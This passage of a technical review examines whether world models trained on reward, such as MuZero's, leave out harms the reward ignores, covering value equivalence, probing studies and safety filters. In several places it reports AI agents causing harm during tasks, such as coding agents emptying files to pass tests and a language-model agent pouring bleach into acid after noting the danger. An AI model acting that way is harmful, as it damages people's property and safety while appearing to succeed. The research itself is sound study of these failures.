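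MuZero uses the environment to rule out illegal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. This does little harm, because the network learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games, and training treats the end of a game as a state that lasts forever.

### What the loss rewards

To train the networks, MuZero takes a recorded run, encodes the observation at time $t$, and feeds the next $K$ actions that the agent really took into the dynamics network ($K = 5$ in the original experiments). It compares the predictions along the way with what happened:

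$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^v\big(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k\big) + \ell^p\big(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k\big) \Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r\big(r_{t+k-1}, \hat r^k\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The functions $\ell^v$, $\ell^p$ and $\ell^r$ measure errors in value, policy and reward, and the last term keeps the network weights $\theta$ small. The reward target is the reward the agent received, and the policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the search policy at that step. The value target $G_{t+k}$ is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next $n$ discounted rewards plus a discounted estimate from the search $n$ steps later. Search usually improves on the raw policy network, so training the network on search results also makes the next search better.

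No term in MuZero's loss trains the model to predict observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The loss also doesn't compare the predicted latent state $z^k$ with the latent state the encoder would compute from the real observation at time $t+k$. Later variants such as EfficientZero add a loss term that makes this comparison.

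In a run where the robot turns left at Start and delivers the parcel, the reward targets are 0 and 1, and the value targets at Start, Hall and Goal are 0.9, 1 and 0. These targets, and the policy target of "left" at Start, are the same whether or not the vase was already broken. The loss therefore allows the latent state to include or omit the vase, and only experiments can show what MuZero's latent states contain.

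MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the three board games without knowing the rules, and it set new records for average scores on the 57 Atari games. This success raised the question of whether its loss leads to a value-equivalent model. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues classified MuZero as seeking equivalence for sequences of actions drawn from the agent's own policy and for two groups of functions, one for the value, which MuZero represents as probabilities over a range of bins, and one for the probability of each action. They suggested that the variety of functions might explain why MuZero outperformed earlier agents with similar models.

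The 2021 paper made the connection more precise for a simplified loss, with squared errors on value and reward and no policy term. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, then

$$C \cdot \mathbb E\big[\ell^{\text{MuZero}}\big] \;\ge\; \big\lVert V^\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K V^\pi \big\rVert^2$$

for some constant $C$. The right-hand side is zero exactly when the model assigns $\pi$ its true value. The proof combines two parts of the loss. The error in the first value prediction limits how far the value network can be from $V^\pi$, and the errors after $K$ steps limit how far the model's $K$-step update can be from the real one. Together these limit the distance on the right, given a mild assumption about how value errors are spread over the states.

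The inequality holds for one policy, and it weights states by how often that policy visits them. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model is right about all deterministic policies. If a robot always turns left, a model can satisfy the inequality and still predict anything after a right turn. Grimm and colleagues therefore changed MuZero to store earlier versions of its policy with their value functions, and trained the model on those too. This slightly improved the median Atari score over 500 million frames per game.

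None of these additions makes the model likely to represent the vase. In the version of the corridor with repeated deliveries, the model has to track the vase only if a policy reacts to it. MuZero's policies, current or stored, work from the latent state, so they can't react to a vase that the latent state omits.

### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

He et al. tested how close a trained MuZero model comes to value equivalence in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole; Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved the networks at several points during training. To measure the model separately from the value network, they added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions and compared the total with the real one.

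They began with the easiest case, the policy that collected the agent's own training data. The errors were close to zero over one or a few steps but grew steadily with the length of the prediction, up to the ten steps (five in Breakout) for which the models had been trained. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their training data.

The models were less accurate for other behaviour. In states that the agent visited, He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the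 policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later, which is a problem because the agent is supposed to find those policies by planning. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because a horizon of five steps is too short for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

The final experiment examined planning. The researchers replaced the value network in the search with random continuations inside the model, so the result depended on the model's quality. They compared the learned model with a perfect one, each with and without the policy prior.

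| Environment | Learned model, no prior | Learned model with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below the perfect model | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

The prior usually saves time by pointing the search at promising moves. In MuZero it also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the futures the search visited had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it. They speculate that MuZero's model helps less by finding new plans than by giving the agent a more powerful representation of values and policies. This fits Schrittwieser and colleagues' result that a fully trained MuZero played Atari well even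 with a single simulation per move.

The findings apply to the original MuZero loss in fairly simple environments, and versions with additional losses may generalise better. But the findings matter for any plan to make an agent careful after training. If a designer adds a penalty for breaking the vase, the best route becomes the one through the Lobby and the Ramp, which the trained robot has almost never taken. Its model would probably be least reliable on that route, and the policy prior would steer the search away from it.

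### Value-aware losses and chance

Value equivalence had a forerunner in value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and co-authors developed from 2013 onwards. They trained the model to minimise its worst error over a set of functions:

$$\max_{v \in \mathcal V} \Big( \sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \big]\, v(s') \Big)^2.$$

Suppose the robot enters the Hall and breaks the vase, but the model gives the breakage a probability of only one half. If $\mathcal V$ contains only functions of place, the loss is zero. If it also contains "vase intact", the real expectation is 0 and the model's is 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.25. A later, iterative version replaces the worst case with the agent's current estimate of the value function, which is closer to what MuZero does. Asadi and co-authors connected the worst-case loss to the transport problem behind bisimulation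 metrics. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function whose values at any two states differ by no more than the distance between those states, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted next states. The penalty for mispredicting the vase then depends on how far apart the chosen distance puts states that differ only in whether the vase is broken.

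Such losses have a flaw when the outcome is uncertain. Training usually compares one observed outcome with one sample from the model, instead of comparing averages. Let $X$ be the value of the next state that occurred and $Y$ the value of a next state drawn independently from the model. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb E[X] - \mathbb E[Y]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

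The model can reduce the last term by predicting less randomness than the environment has. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, a perfectly accurate model has an expected loss of 0.5, while a model that always predicts a nonexistent state worth 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Statisticians call such a loss uncalibrated because minimising it can lead to the wrong answer. Comparing averages of many samples, or subtracting the model's own variance from the loss, corrects this.

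Grimm and colleagues' inequality for MuZero doesn't conflict with this, because it discards the variance terms and so shows that a low loss is sufficient for value equivalence, not that it is necessary. MuZero avoids the problem by using a deterministic dynamics network, which outputs a single next latent state for each action. But that latent state then has to represent all possible outcomes. If the reward did penalize breaking a vase, and a careless turn had a one in ten chance of breaking it, the model could account for the risk by predicting a slightly lower value, and a designer could not read the probability of breakage from that value.

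### A proof for linear systems

For deep networks there is no proof that training on reward and value finds a good latent state. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, proved it for a standard problem in control theory. The state $x_t$ is a vector that changes linearly, the controller sees only noisy linear measurements $y_t$, and it tries to keep a quadratic cost low:

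$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t, \qquad c_t = x_t^\top Q\, x_t + a_t^\top R\, a_t,$$

where $w_t$ and $e_t$ are random noise. The method never tries to predict the measurements. It applies random actions and records the costs, then fits a quadratic function of the recent measurements and actions to the total cost over the next $d$ steps, where $d$ is the number of components of $x$. Factoring the fitted matrix yields the encoder. The method then learns how the latent state changes and computes the best controller for the learned system. With $T$ steps of data, the controller's average cost exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/T$.

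Tian and colleagues study two ways of learning the latent dynamics. One predicts the next latent state directly. The other resembles MuZero and predicts only the later costs, which leads to a problem they call coordinate misalignment. The cost depends on the length of the latent vector, which rotation doesn't change, so the encoder and the dynamics can each predict costs perfectly while using coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. The predictions then fail when the controller chains them together. Tian and colleagues estimate the rotation and correct for it, while MuZero avoids this problem by predicting several steps ahead. Learning from costs also takes more data than learning from measurements, since each step supplies a single number instead of a whole vector.

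The guarantee depends on an assumption that matters for side effects. Every component of the state must show up in the cost within $d$ steps, or formally

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} (A^t)^\top Q\, A^t \succeq \mu^2 I \qquad \text{for some } \mu > 0.$$

Suppose a cleaning robot's state consists of its distance from a target and the amount of dust it has stirred up, and only the distance enters the cost. If the dust never affects the distance, the sum on the left is zero in the dust direction and the assumption fails. Neither the matrix that the method fits nor the latent state would contain any information about the dust.

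Any penalty for dust, however small, restores the assumption. But the method chooses the number of components in the latent state by counting the fitted matrix's eigenvalues above a threshold, and a very small penalty produces a very small eigenvalue. With limited data, the method could treat that eigenvalue as noise and leave dust out of the latent state. The theorem also requires disturbances to die out when the controller does nothing. Dust settles, but a broken vase stays broken, so the theorem would not cover permanent damage even if the designer penalized it.

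## The argument that such a model leaves out harm

A controller that learns only from costs can lose track of dust, and a robot that learns only from deliveries can lose track of a vase. Both are cases of a general argument about agents trained on reward:

1. Training for return favours models that keep only what affects return.
2. Some harms do not affect the agent's return.
3. So the agent's model need not represent those harms.
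4. An agent cannot avoid a harm that it does not represent, report it or answer questions about it.

Line 3 is a weak inference. It follows from line 2 and the theory of state abstraction, because an agent with the leaner model can get just as much reward. Concluding that a model actually omits the harm also requires line 1, which is a claim about what training does in practice.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, raised a similar worry about symbolic planning, where a program searches for actions that make a list of goal facts true. People used to write the model and the goal together, so the goal usually covered the modelled changes they cared about. But someone who sets goals for a learned model may not know which facts it contains. The model may have no fact for "the vase is broken", in which case the goal can't directly require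 an intact vase.

They also suggested that a general-purpose learned model with a large vocabulary might include harms that its user never thought of, which would let a planner look for plans that avoid them. In their example, a truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's model records which grid cells are oily, so a planner can find a plan that cleans a few of them. But people wrote that model by hand and included the oil. The example shows what a planner can do with the right vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether a learned model would have that vocabulary.

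### Does training strip a model down?

If an agent loses a feature that reward doesn't depend on, despite having room for it, that is evidence for line 1. Pendharkar's toy encoder lost the unrewarded patch in this way. A network trained only on reward that still holds features its reward never depended on would be evidence against line 1, and probing experiments on trained agents test for this.

Participants in an online forum disagreed about how far training goes in a network that plays Othello. One argued that all agents that play perfectly must become value-equivalent, so they would waste resources by keeping a full picture of the board. In a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move, the best agent would learn to press the button and nothing else about Othello. Chess endgame tables also play perfectly but contain no recognisable concept of chess.

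The other participant replied that this describes a limit that real training seldom reaches. Many networks carry out the same best policy, some with a model of the game and some with rules of thumb, and which one training finds depends on where the network starts and how it changes. The first participant agreed that a large language model placed in a robot would probably never train long enough to lose its general knowledge, but said that a small, fast model trained to copy the large one's behaviour might well lack that knowledge. A safety check that reads harms from the large model's internals would then fail on the small one.

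The argument from the limit is also too strong, because training on return alone does not remove extra knowledge that a model already has. The button example is convincing because its network starts from scratch, and training on return would not teach it that knowledge.

### Harms that the return misses

The clearest evidence for line 2 is an agent that completes its task and does damage on the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searched for such cases among coding agents. One language model made a small, innocent-looking change to an existing task and wrote a test for a particular kind of damage. A second model attempted the task, and the search kept the change if the attempt passed the original test and also did the damage. In one case, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the text twice. The agent meets this requirement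 by emptying the source file.

On the 150 best cases, frontier agents that had played no part in building the benchmark completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without the damage. The search selected for damage, so these figures don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary work. A better guide is *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which found unauthorised changes in 12.8 per cent of successful runs. Whatever the rate, a reward computed from the original tests would be the same for an emptied file and an intact one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. A latent state can be sufficient for the task but not for safety, because two histories may predict the same reward and still differ in something that determines which action is safe.

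Harms that later affect the agent's own reward would be evidence against line 2. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar noted in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that a side effect often does not harm the current task but may hinder later ones. A reward that covers a longer period or more tasks therefore reflects more harms.

The corridor example shows how little of this feedback is enough to bring the vase into the model, and how much more it takes to protect the vase. Suppose that when the vase is broken, the last step into Goal fails with probability $p$, because a shard jams a wheel. The robot is then stuck for good and earns nothing. From Start, with the vase intact, the action values are

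$$Q^*(\text{Start}, \text{left}) = 0.9\,(1-p), \qquad Q^*(\text{Start}, \text{right}) = 0.81.$$

| Chance that a broken vase blocks delivery | Left | Right | Best action | Blocks in the coarsest bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Left | 4, without the vase |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.81 | Left | 7, with the vase |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Tie | 7, with the vase |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.81 | Right | 7, with the vase |

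At any $p$ above 0, the last step yields less reward on average with a broken vase than with an intact one, so the splitting procedure separates the two. The difference then spreads back to the Lobby and to Start. (Goal stays a single block, which now also contains the stuck robot, since no reward follows either one.) A model that meets the strictest condition must therefore represent the vase at $p = 0.05$. Representing the vase does not stop the robot from breaking it, because the risk lowers the expected return by 0.045 while the short route raises it by 0.09. The robot takes the long way only when $p$ is above 0.1.

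The threshold is $1-\gamma$, so a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would avoid breaking the vase at any $p$ above 0.01. The calculation does not include the vase's value to its owner. As with a small penalty, an approximate abstraction can cancel the effect of a small $p$. For example, a tolerance of 0.05 on the action values is enough at $p = 0.05$.

### Where the harm drops out of the decision

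The robot that breaks the vase at $p = 0.05$ behaves the same as the robot that cannot tell shards from a vase, but a designer would have to treat them differently.

| State of affairs | The robot at Start | What the designer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is not encoded | Its latent state is the same for an intact and a broken vase | The sensors, the encoder or the signal that trains the encoder |
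| It is encoded but not predicted forward | It would register shards in the Hall, but its model predicts an intact vase there | The predictive model, or the planner's margin of caution |
| It is predicted but carries no weight | Its model predicts shards, and left is still worth 0.9 | The reward, or a penalty computed from the prediction |
| It carries weight | Its model predicts shards, and left is worth less than 0.9 | Nothing, if the weight is large enough; otherwise its size |

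Klassen and colleagues list ways in which people come to set incomplete goals, and their list covers the first three rows. The model may lack the vocabulary for the harm, its dynamics may wrongly show the harm as impossible, or the person may not think of the harm or know that the model has a fact for it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something safety-relevant goes wrong, and warn that a collision alone doesn't identify that stage. They call for different evidence at each stage: probes for the latent state, tests on rare hazards for predictions, and independent checks for the ranking of plans.

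Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found that a world model's latent state left out a harm that was visible in the camera images. In their simulated maze, a planner steers a ball towards a goal, and a block that appears only in the images may stand in the way. The world model learned by predicting its next latent state and inferring actions, without safety labels. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes in which the two scenes differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other.

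They tested the latent states with a safety filter, a classifier that checks each planned action and brakes if it looks dangerous. A filter that read the planner's latent state separated none of the 600 pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised this only to 10 per cent, but a second encoder, trained on the labels alone, reached 86 per cent. With this encoder, the planner reached 72 per cent of its goals, as many as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent. The other two filters braked so often that the planner reached only 39 and 32 per cent of its goals.

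This result comes from one maze, and the world model had no reward signal, so it doesn't test line 1. It does show that training can drop a feature even when it matters for the task. Mootz and colleagues also proved that a filter that reads only the latent state can't make up for the lost information, because it must treat two scenes with the same latent state alike. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the sensors captured it.

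Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when the sensors do miss something. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the safety filter left the pan there in 17 of 20 trials, while a version that also had an infrared camera always lifted it. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, and the resulting filter lifted the pan every time using only the colour camera. It often lifted the pan too early because colour images still contained little information about the temperature.

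Their second task separates encoding from prediction. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A linear probe detected spills from the encoded colour image with 99 per cent accuracy, so the encoding did contain the spill once the rice had fallen. Before the rice fell, however, the model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor did so for only one movement. Lowering the alarm threshold limited spills to 14 per cent of the trials with a full bottle for both models, but the arm then also failed to pour from 82 per cent of the empty bottles when using the model without touch, against 40 per cent when using the model with it.

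Language-model agents often act unsafely even when they can recognise the harm. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old on 328 risky scenarios. The models recognised the danger more than 98 per cent of the time when asked about a risky action in the abstract, and 78 per cent of the time on average when shown a record of an agent taking that action. When they had to act themselves, they behaved safely in only 13 per cent of cases.

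The gap persists in newer systems. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When they could reason first, they judged that they should stop on 90 to 97 per cent of harmful tasks, but they often confirmed the harmful action anyway. In *SayDo* (2026), which covers both chat and simulated robots, models flagged the hazard before acting in 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes. One model reasoned that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid releases chlorine gas, planned to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach into the acid in the simulator.

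That model represented and predicted the harm, but either the operator's instruction outweighed the harm or the harm had no weight at all, so a better encoder would not have helped. The cause is harder to identify in the 32 per cent of unsafe robot episodes where the models never mentioned the hazard, because a model can represent something without writing it down, and its written reasoning may not match what drives its actions. Noticing a danger may also not be enough. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), unsafe actions became less common mainly when models explicitly assessed a risk rather than only noticing it.

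### Avoiding, reporting and answering questions

Line 4 rests on the fact that the agent treats two situations with the same latent state alike, in its actions, its values and any answer it computes from that state. Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *My AGI Threat Model* describes a future AI agent with a world model, a value function and a planner, much like MuZero. The value function takes the world model's latent variables as input, so the agent can value only what its world model contains. Byrnes compares this to people, who can like football because they have a concept of it but cannot like or dislike a pattern they have never conceived of.

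The reward function has no such limit, since its programmer can make it respond to anything, including a sensor that detects shards. If the reward function penalizes something the world model lacks, the learning algorithm has to attribute the penalty to something the world model contains. A robot that tracks only places would attribute a penalty for shards to the Hall. Byrnes lists such wrong attributions among the reasons an agent's values may differ from its rewards.

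But Byrnes also assumes that the agent keeps learning while in use and acquires a common-sense understanding of the world. Such an agent would probably represent the vase. The post therefore supports line 4 and gives little support to line 1. Byrnes is mainly concerned about an agent that understands the world well and pursues goals that nobody wants.

Line 4 also needs a qualification, because an agent can avoid a harm without representing it. Suppose the robot that tracks only places starts every run with an intact vase, and $p$ is 0.2. The robot learns from experience that turning left is worth 0.72 and takes the Ramp, although nothing in its latent state corresponds to the vase. If somebody then moved the vase to the Ramp, the robot would keep taking the Ramp and breaking the vase until new experience changed its estimates.

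People can also prevent the harm themselves. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and has a person rearrange the surroundings. In the corridor, the person would take the vase out of the Hall. Similarly, the robot need not report the harm, because a person who knows where the vase stands can ask for its route and work out whether the vase is at risk.

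These workarounds depend on a person knowing about the vase. When the model has that knowledge, a designer can use it directly. Tang and colleagues added a step that restated the situation in general terms, then had a second instance of the same language model review each proposed action. Safe behaviour rose from 18 to 80 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9 to 72 per cent for GPT-4o. A reviewer that shares a latent state without the vase would have no basis for rejecting an action that breaks it.

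### Proposals to build risk into the model

Some researchers conclude that safety has to shape the latent state from the beginning. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, use the example of a car that turns left across oncoming traffic. The most likely future is a clear crossing, but a pedestrian may step out from behind an obstruction, and that less likely future should decide whether the car accelerates. If the model has dropped the obstruction from its latent state, a risk score computed afterwards cannot reliably restore it. They therefore propose a joint training loss of the form

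$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{dynamics}} + \lambda_v \mathcal L_{\text{value}} + \lambda_r \mathcal L_{\text{risk}} + \lambda_m \mathcal L_{\text{recovery}},$$

where the last two terms measure errors in predicting how close the system is to danger and whether it could still recover.

Ma and colleagues offer this as a research direction and report no experiments. The jointly trained model of Mootz and colleagues is a simple, related approach, and its extra safety loss hardly changed what the latent state kept. They tried only one training run with one weight on the safety loss, so other settings might do better. A separate encoder worked in that maze because the designers already knew that collisions were the danger and could label them.

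The proposal also has the difficulty in line 2. Ma and colleagues suggest testing whether a possible future matters by checking whether including it changes the ranking of actions, which actions are admissible, or how much evidence the agent needs before acting. In the corridor with $p = 0.05$, the future in which the delivery fails changes none of these, unless the designer has set a rule about vases or blocked deliveries. With $p = 0$, the broken vase changes none of them. A rule against breaking vases would make it matter, but somebody would have to think of the vase first, as they would to add a penalty to the reward.

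Klassen and colleagues recommend that researchers put more effort into learning effects of an action beyond those relevant to a particular objective, which does not depend on such a list. A model trained that way would have to use capacity to represent every startled bird as well as the vase, and reward-based abstraction was meant to avoid this.

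## What trained agents turn out to encode

Whether training makes a model lose information about harms that the reward ignores is an empirical question. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to read a given variable from a network's internal activity. Researchers have probed chess programs, Atari agents and robot world models, but almost always for variables that matter to the task.

### How a probe works

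To probe the robot in the corridor for the vase, a researcher freezes its network, feeds it many observations, and records the latent state $z$ for each one along with the true condition of the vase, which the simulator knows. The researcher then fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, to part of the data:

$$\hat v = w^\top z + b.$$

The remaining data show how well the formula predicts the variable $v$. For a yes-or-no variable the score is the share of correct answers. For a quantity such as a position it is

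$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat v)^2}{\sum (v - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of $v$. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. A negative score is worse than that, usually because the probe has fitted noise in its training data.

A probe can score well on a variable that the latent state doesn't contain. Suppose the vase starts intact and the robot takes each route equally often. A short run passes through three states and a long run through four. If the latent state records only the robot's place, the probe can still correctly predict "broken" in the Hall and "intact" at Start, in the Lobby and on the Ramp. Only Goal is ambiguous, so the probe gets six of the seven states right. The researcher can avoid this by placing the robot by hand so that each place appears equally often with the vase intact and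 broken, which lowers the score from place alone to 50 per cent.

Several controls guard against other false positives. One is to probe an untrained network, because random weights scramble an image but preserve the information in it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a linear probe could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image-recognition network. Being able to read a variable from a trained network is therefore no evidence that training put it there. Another control is to shuffle the correct answers before fitting the probe. If the probe still scores well, it has memorised its data. A third is to probe the raw input. No network can add information to its input, but this comparison shows whether the network has made the information easier to read.

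A low probe score can also mislead, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, passed the exact state of a simulated cart and pole through a nonlinear function that loses no information. A linear probe recovered the state poorly from the output, while a probe with hidden layers recovered it perfectly. A more flexible probe finds more, but it may also compute a variable that the network never computed.

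*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used all three controls on two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each screen into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next screen by gradually removing noise. Zhang ran 10,000 frames of each game through the models and took the objects' true positions from the console's memory. These are the $R^2$ scores of linear probes for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The scores for the two world models come from the best layer.

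| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about what the models learned, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The stronger evidence is that both models made the ball's position much easier to read. The untrained control is less convincing because its probe scores are far below zero. This suggests that the probes overfitted, so the scores may reflect the probes' settings as much as the network.

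### A readable variable may not be used

A good probe score means that the variable can be decoded from the latent state, but the agent may not use it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) add in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that probing can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it.

A stronger test is to change the internal activity and see what follows. Zhang pushed the hidden state $h$ of IRIS along the direction $\hat w$ that the probe had found,

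$$h' = h + \alpha\, \hat w,$$

and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They changed more as the push $\alpha$ grew, with a correlation of 0.97 for both ball and paddle. Pushes along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball direction. Zhang concluded that the model uses these variables. That may well be true, but a large enough push in any direction would probably disturb the predictions, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured the size of the change and not whether the ball turned up in the right place.

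Chen and Liu did check what the change represented, using a simulated world of two moving objects. They altered the 192-number hidden state of a recurrent network along four directions chosen to represent a different velocity for one object. The network then ran on its own for 12 steps and predicted a future close to the one that the new velocity would have caused. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tracks the alteration through those steps. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of it still lay along the original four directions, although a different set of four, calculated from the network's own dynamics, captured most of it. A designer who found a "broken vase" direction in the robot's current latent state therefore could not assume that the same direction represents a broken vase in its predicted future states.

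Interventions can also be hard to carry out or interpret. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king, and moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so one concept can't be changed on the board without affecting others. Changing the network's internal activity isn't constrained by the rules of chess, but it may create a state that never occurs in play and so make the network's later computations meaningless.

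A latent state can also encode a variable that the planner cannot use. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a model that learns by predicting its own next latent state, without using rewards or reconstructing images. Its planner simulates many action sequences and favors those whose final latent state is closest to that of a goal image. In a simple environment of two rooms joined by a door, the model matched or beat a rival on every probe for the agent's position but still planned worse.

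Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced a failure of this kind to the planner's measure of distance. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an $R^2$ of 0.992. But the distance between latent states stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart, and beyond 120 units it shrank, so a step away from the goal could look like progress. The planner reached 26 per cent of goals that were 100 steps away. Singh left the model untouched and changed only the planner's cost:

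| Cost that the planner minimises | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Distance between latent states | 26% |
| Distance between positions read by the probe | 88% |
| Learned estimate of the number of steps between two images | 98% |

The results come from one environment with one training run per model, and on the original developers' model the order of the last two reversed, at 70 and 34 per cent. Still, the second row is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a penalty to a finished model, because a penalty computed from a probe changed what the agent did. If the robot's latent state encodes the vase, a designer could perhaps read it out with a probe and penalize the robot for breaking it.

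Other results from 2026 fit this picture. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working versions of a model on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Probe scores differed by less than 0.03 between versions, while success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) traced where the useful information is lost. They ran 300 action sequences in the simulator from each of 64 starting positions and ranked the sequences by latent distance, once using the model's predicted latent states and once using encoded images of the real outcomes. For LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.19 with predictions and 0.63 with real outcomes, so prediction had lost much of the information the encoder could supply. On a task with a cube, both correlations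 were near zero, which suggests that the latent distance itself was at fault.

### What agents trained on results keep

The argument about harm concerns agents that learn from reward, and AlphaZero is a pure example. Its network learned chess only from self-play, by predicting the result and the moves that its search preferred. McGrath and colleagues took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They fitted linear probes for these concepts to each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for each probe. They also probed the raw input and fitted probes to random numbers as a control.

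Many concepts became readable at about 32,000 training steps, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly. By 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score with an $R^2$ above 0.75. The network also learned to represent whether the opponent threatened checkmate, although it was not directly trained to do so.

Some concepts, including threats and the difference in the number of pieces, were easiest to read in the trained network's early layers and much harder to read in the later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The choice of layer therefore matters for the vase too, because an encoder could represent the shards in its first layers and lose them before the latent state from which the agent plans. But all the chess concepts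 are relevant to winning, so the AlphaZero results don't show what happens to a feature that is irrelevant to the result.

The same is true of the studies of MuZero. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained it on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They gave it a latent state of only four numbers and plotted the result. The plot preserved most of the structure of the car's position and velocity, though bent and stretched, with states of similar value close together. Mountain Car has one starting region and one goal, so states close in time also have similar values, and the experiment doesn't show which kind of closeness shaped the latent space. The corridor could separate the two, since Start and the Lobby have the same value but turning right leads from one to the other.

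De Vries and colleagues also found that the encoder's latent states during a run lay in a different region of the latent space from those the dynamics network predicted for the same actions. A probe fitted to encoded observations may therefore be less accurate on predicted states. Singh found this problem with the original LeWorldModel, where an estimator fitted to real images made errors 74 per cent larger on predicted states.

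*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the latent state, on two board games and three Atari games. The decoder reconstructed the stones in Go and Gomoku accurately but left out the ball in Breakout. That agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, against 383 for one without a decoder, and scoring that high requires tracking the ball. The latent state must have contained the ball in some form that the decoder failed to draw, perhaps because the ball covers so few pixels that omitting it barely changes the error over the whole image. An object's absence from a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latent state omits it. Accurately reconstructed stones are also weak evidence about what ordinary MuZero encodes, because training the decoder pushed the latent state to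 keep them.

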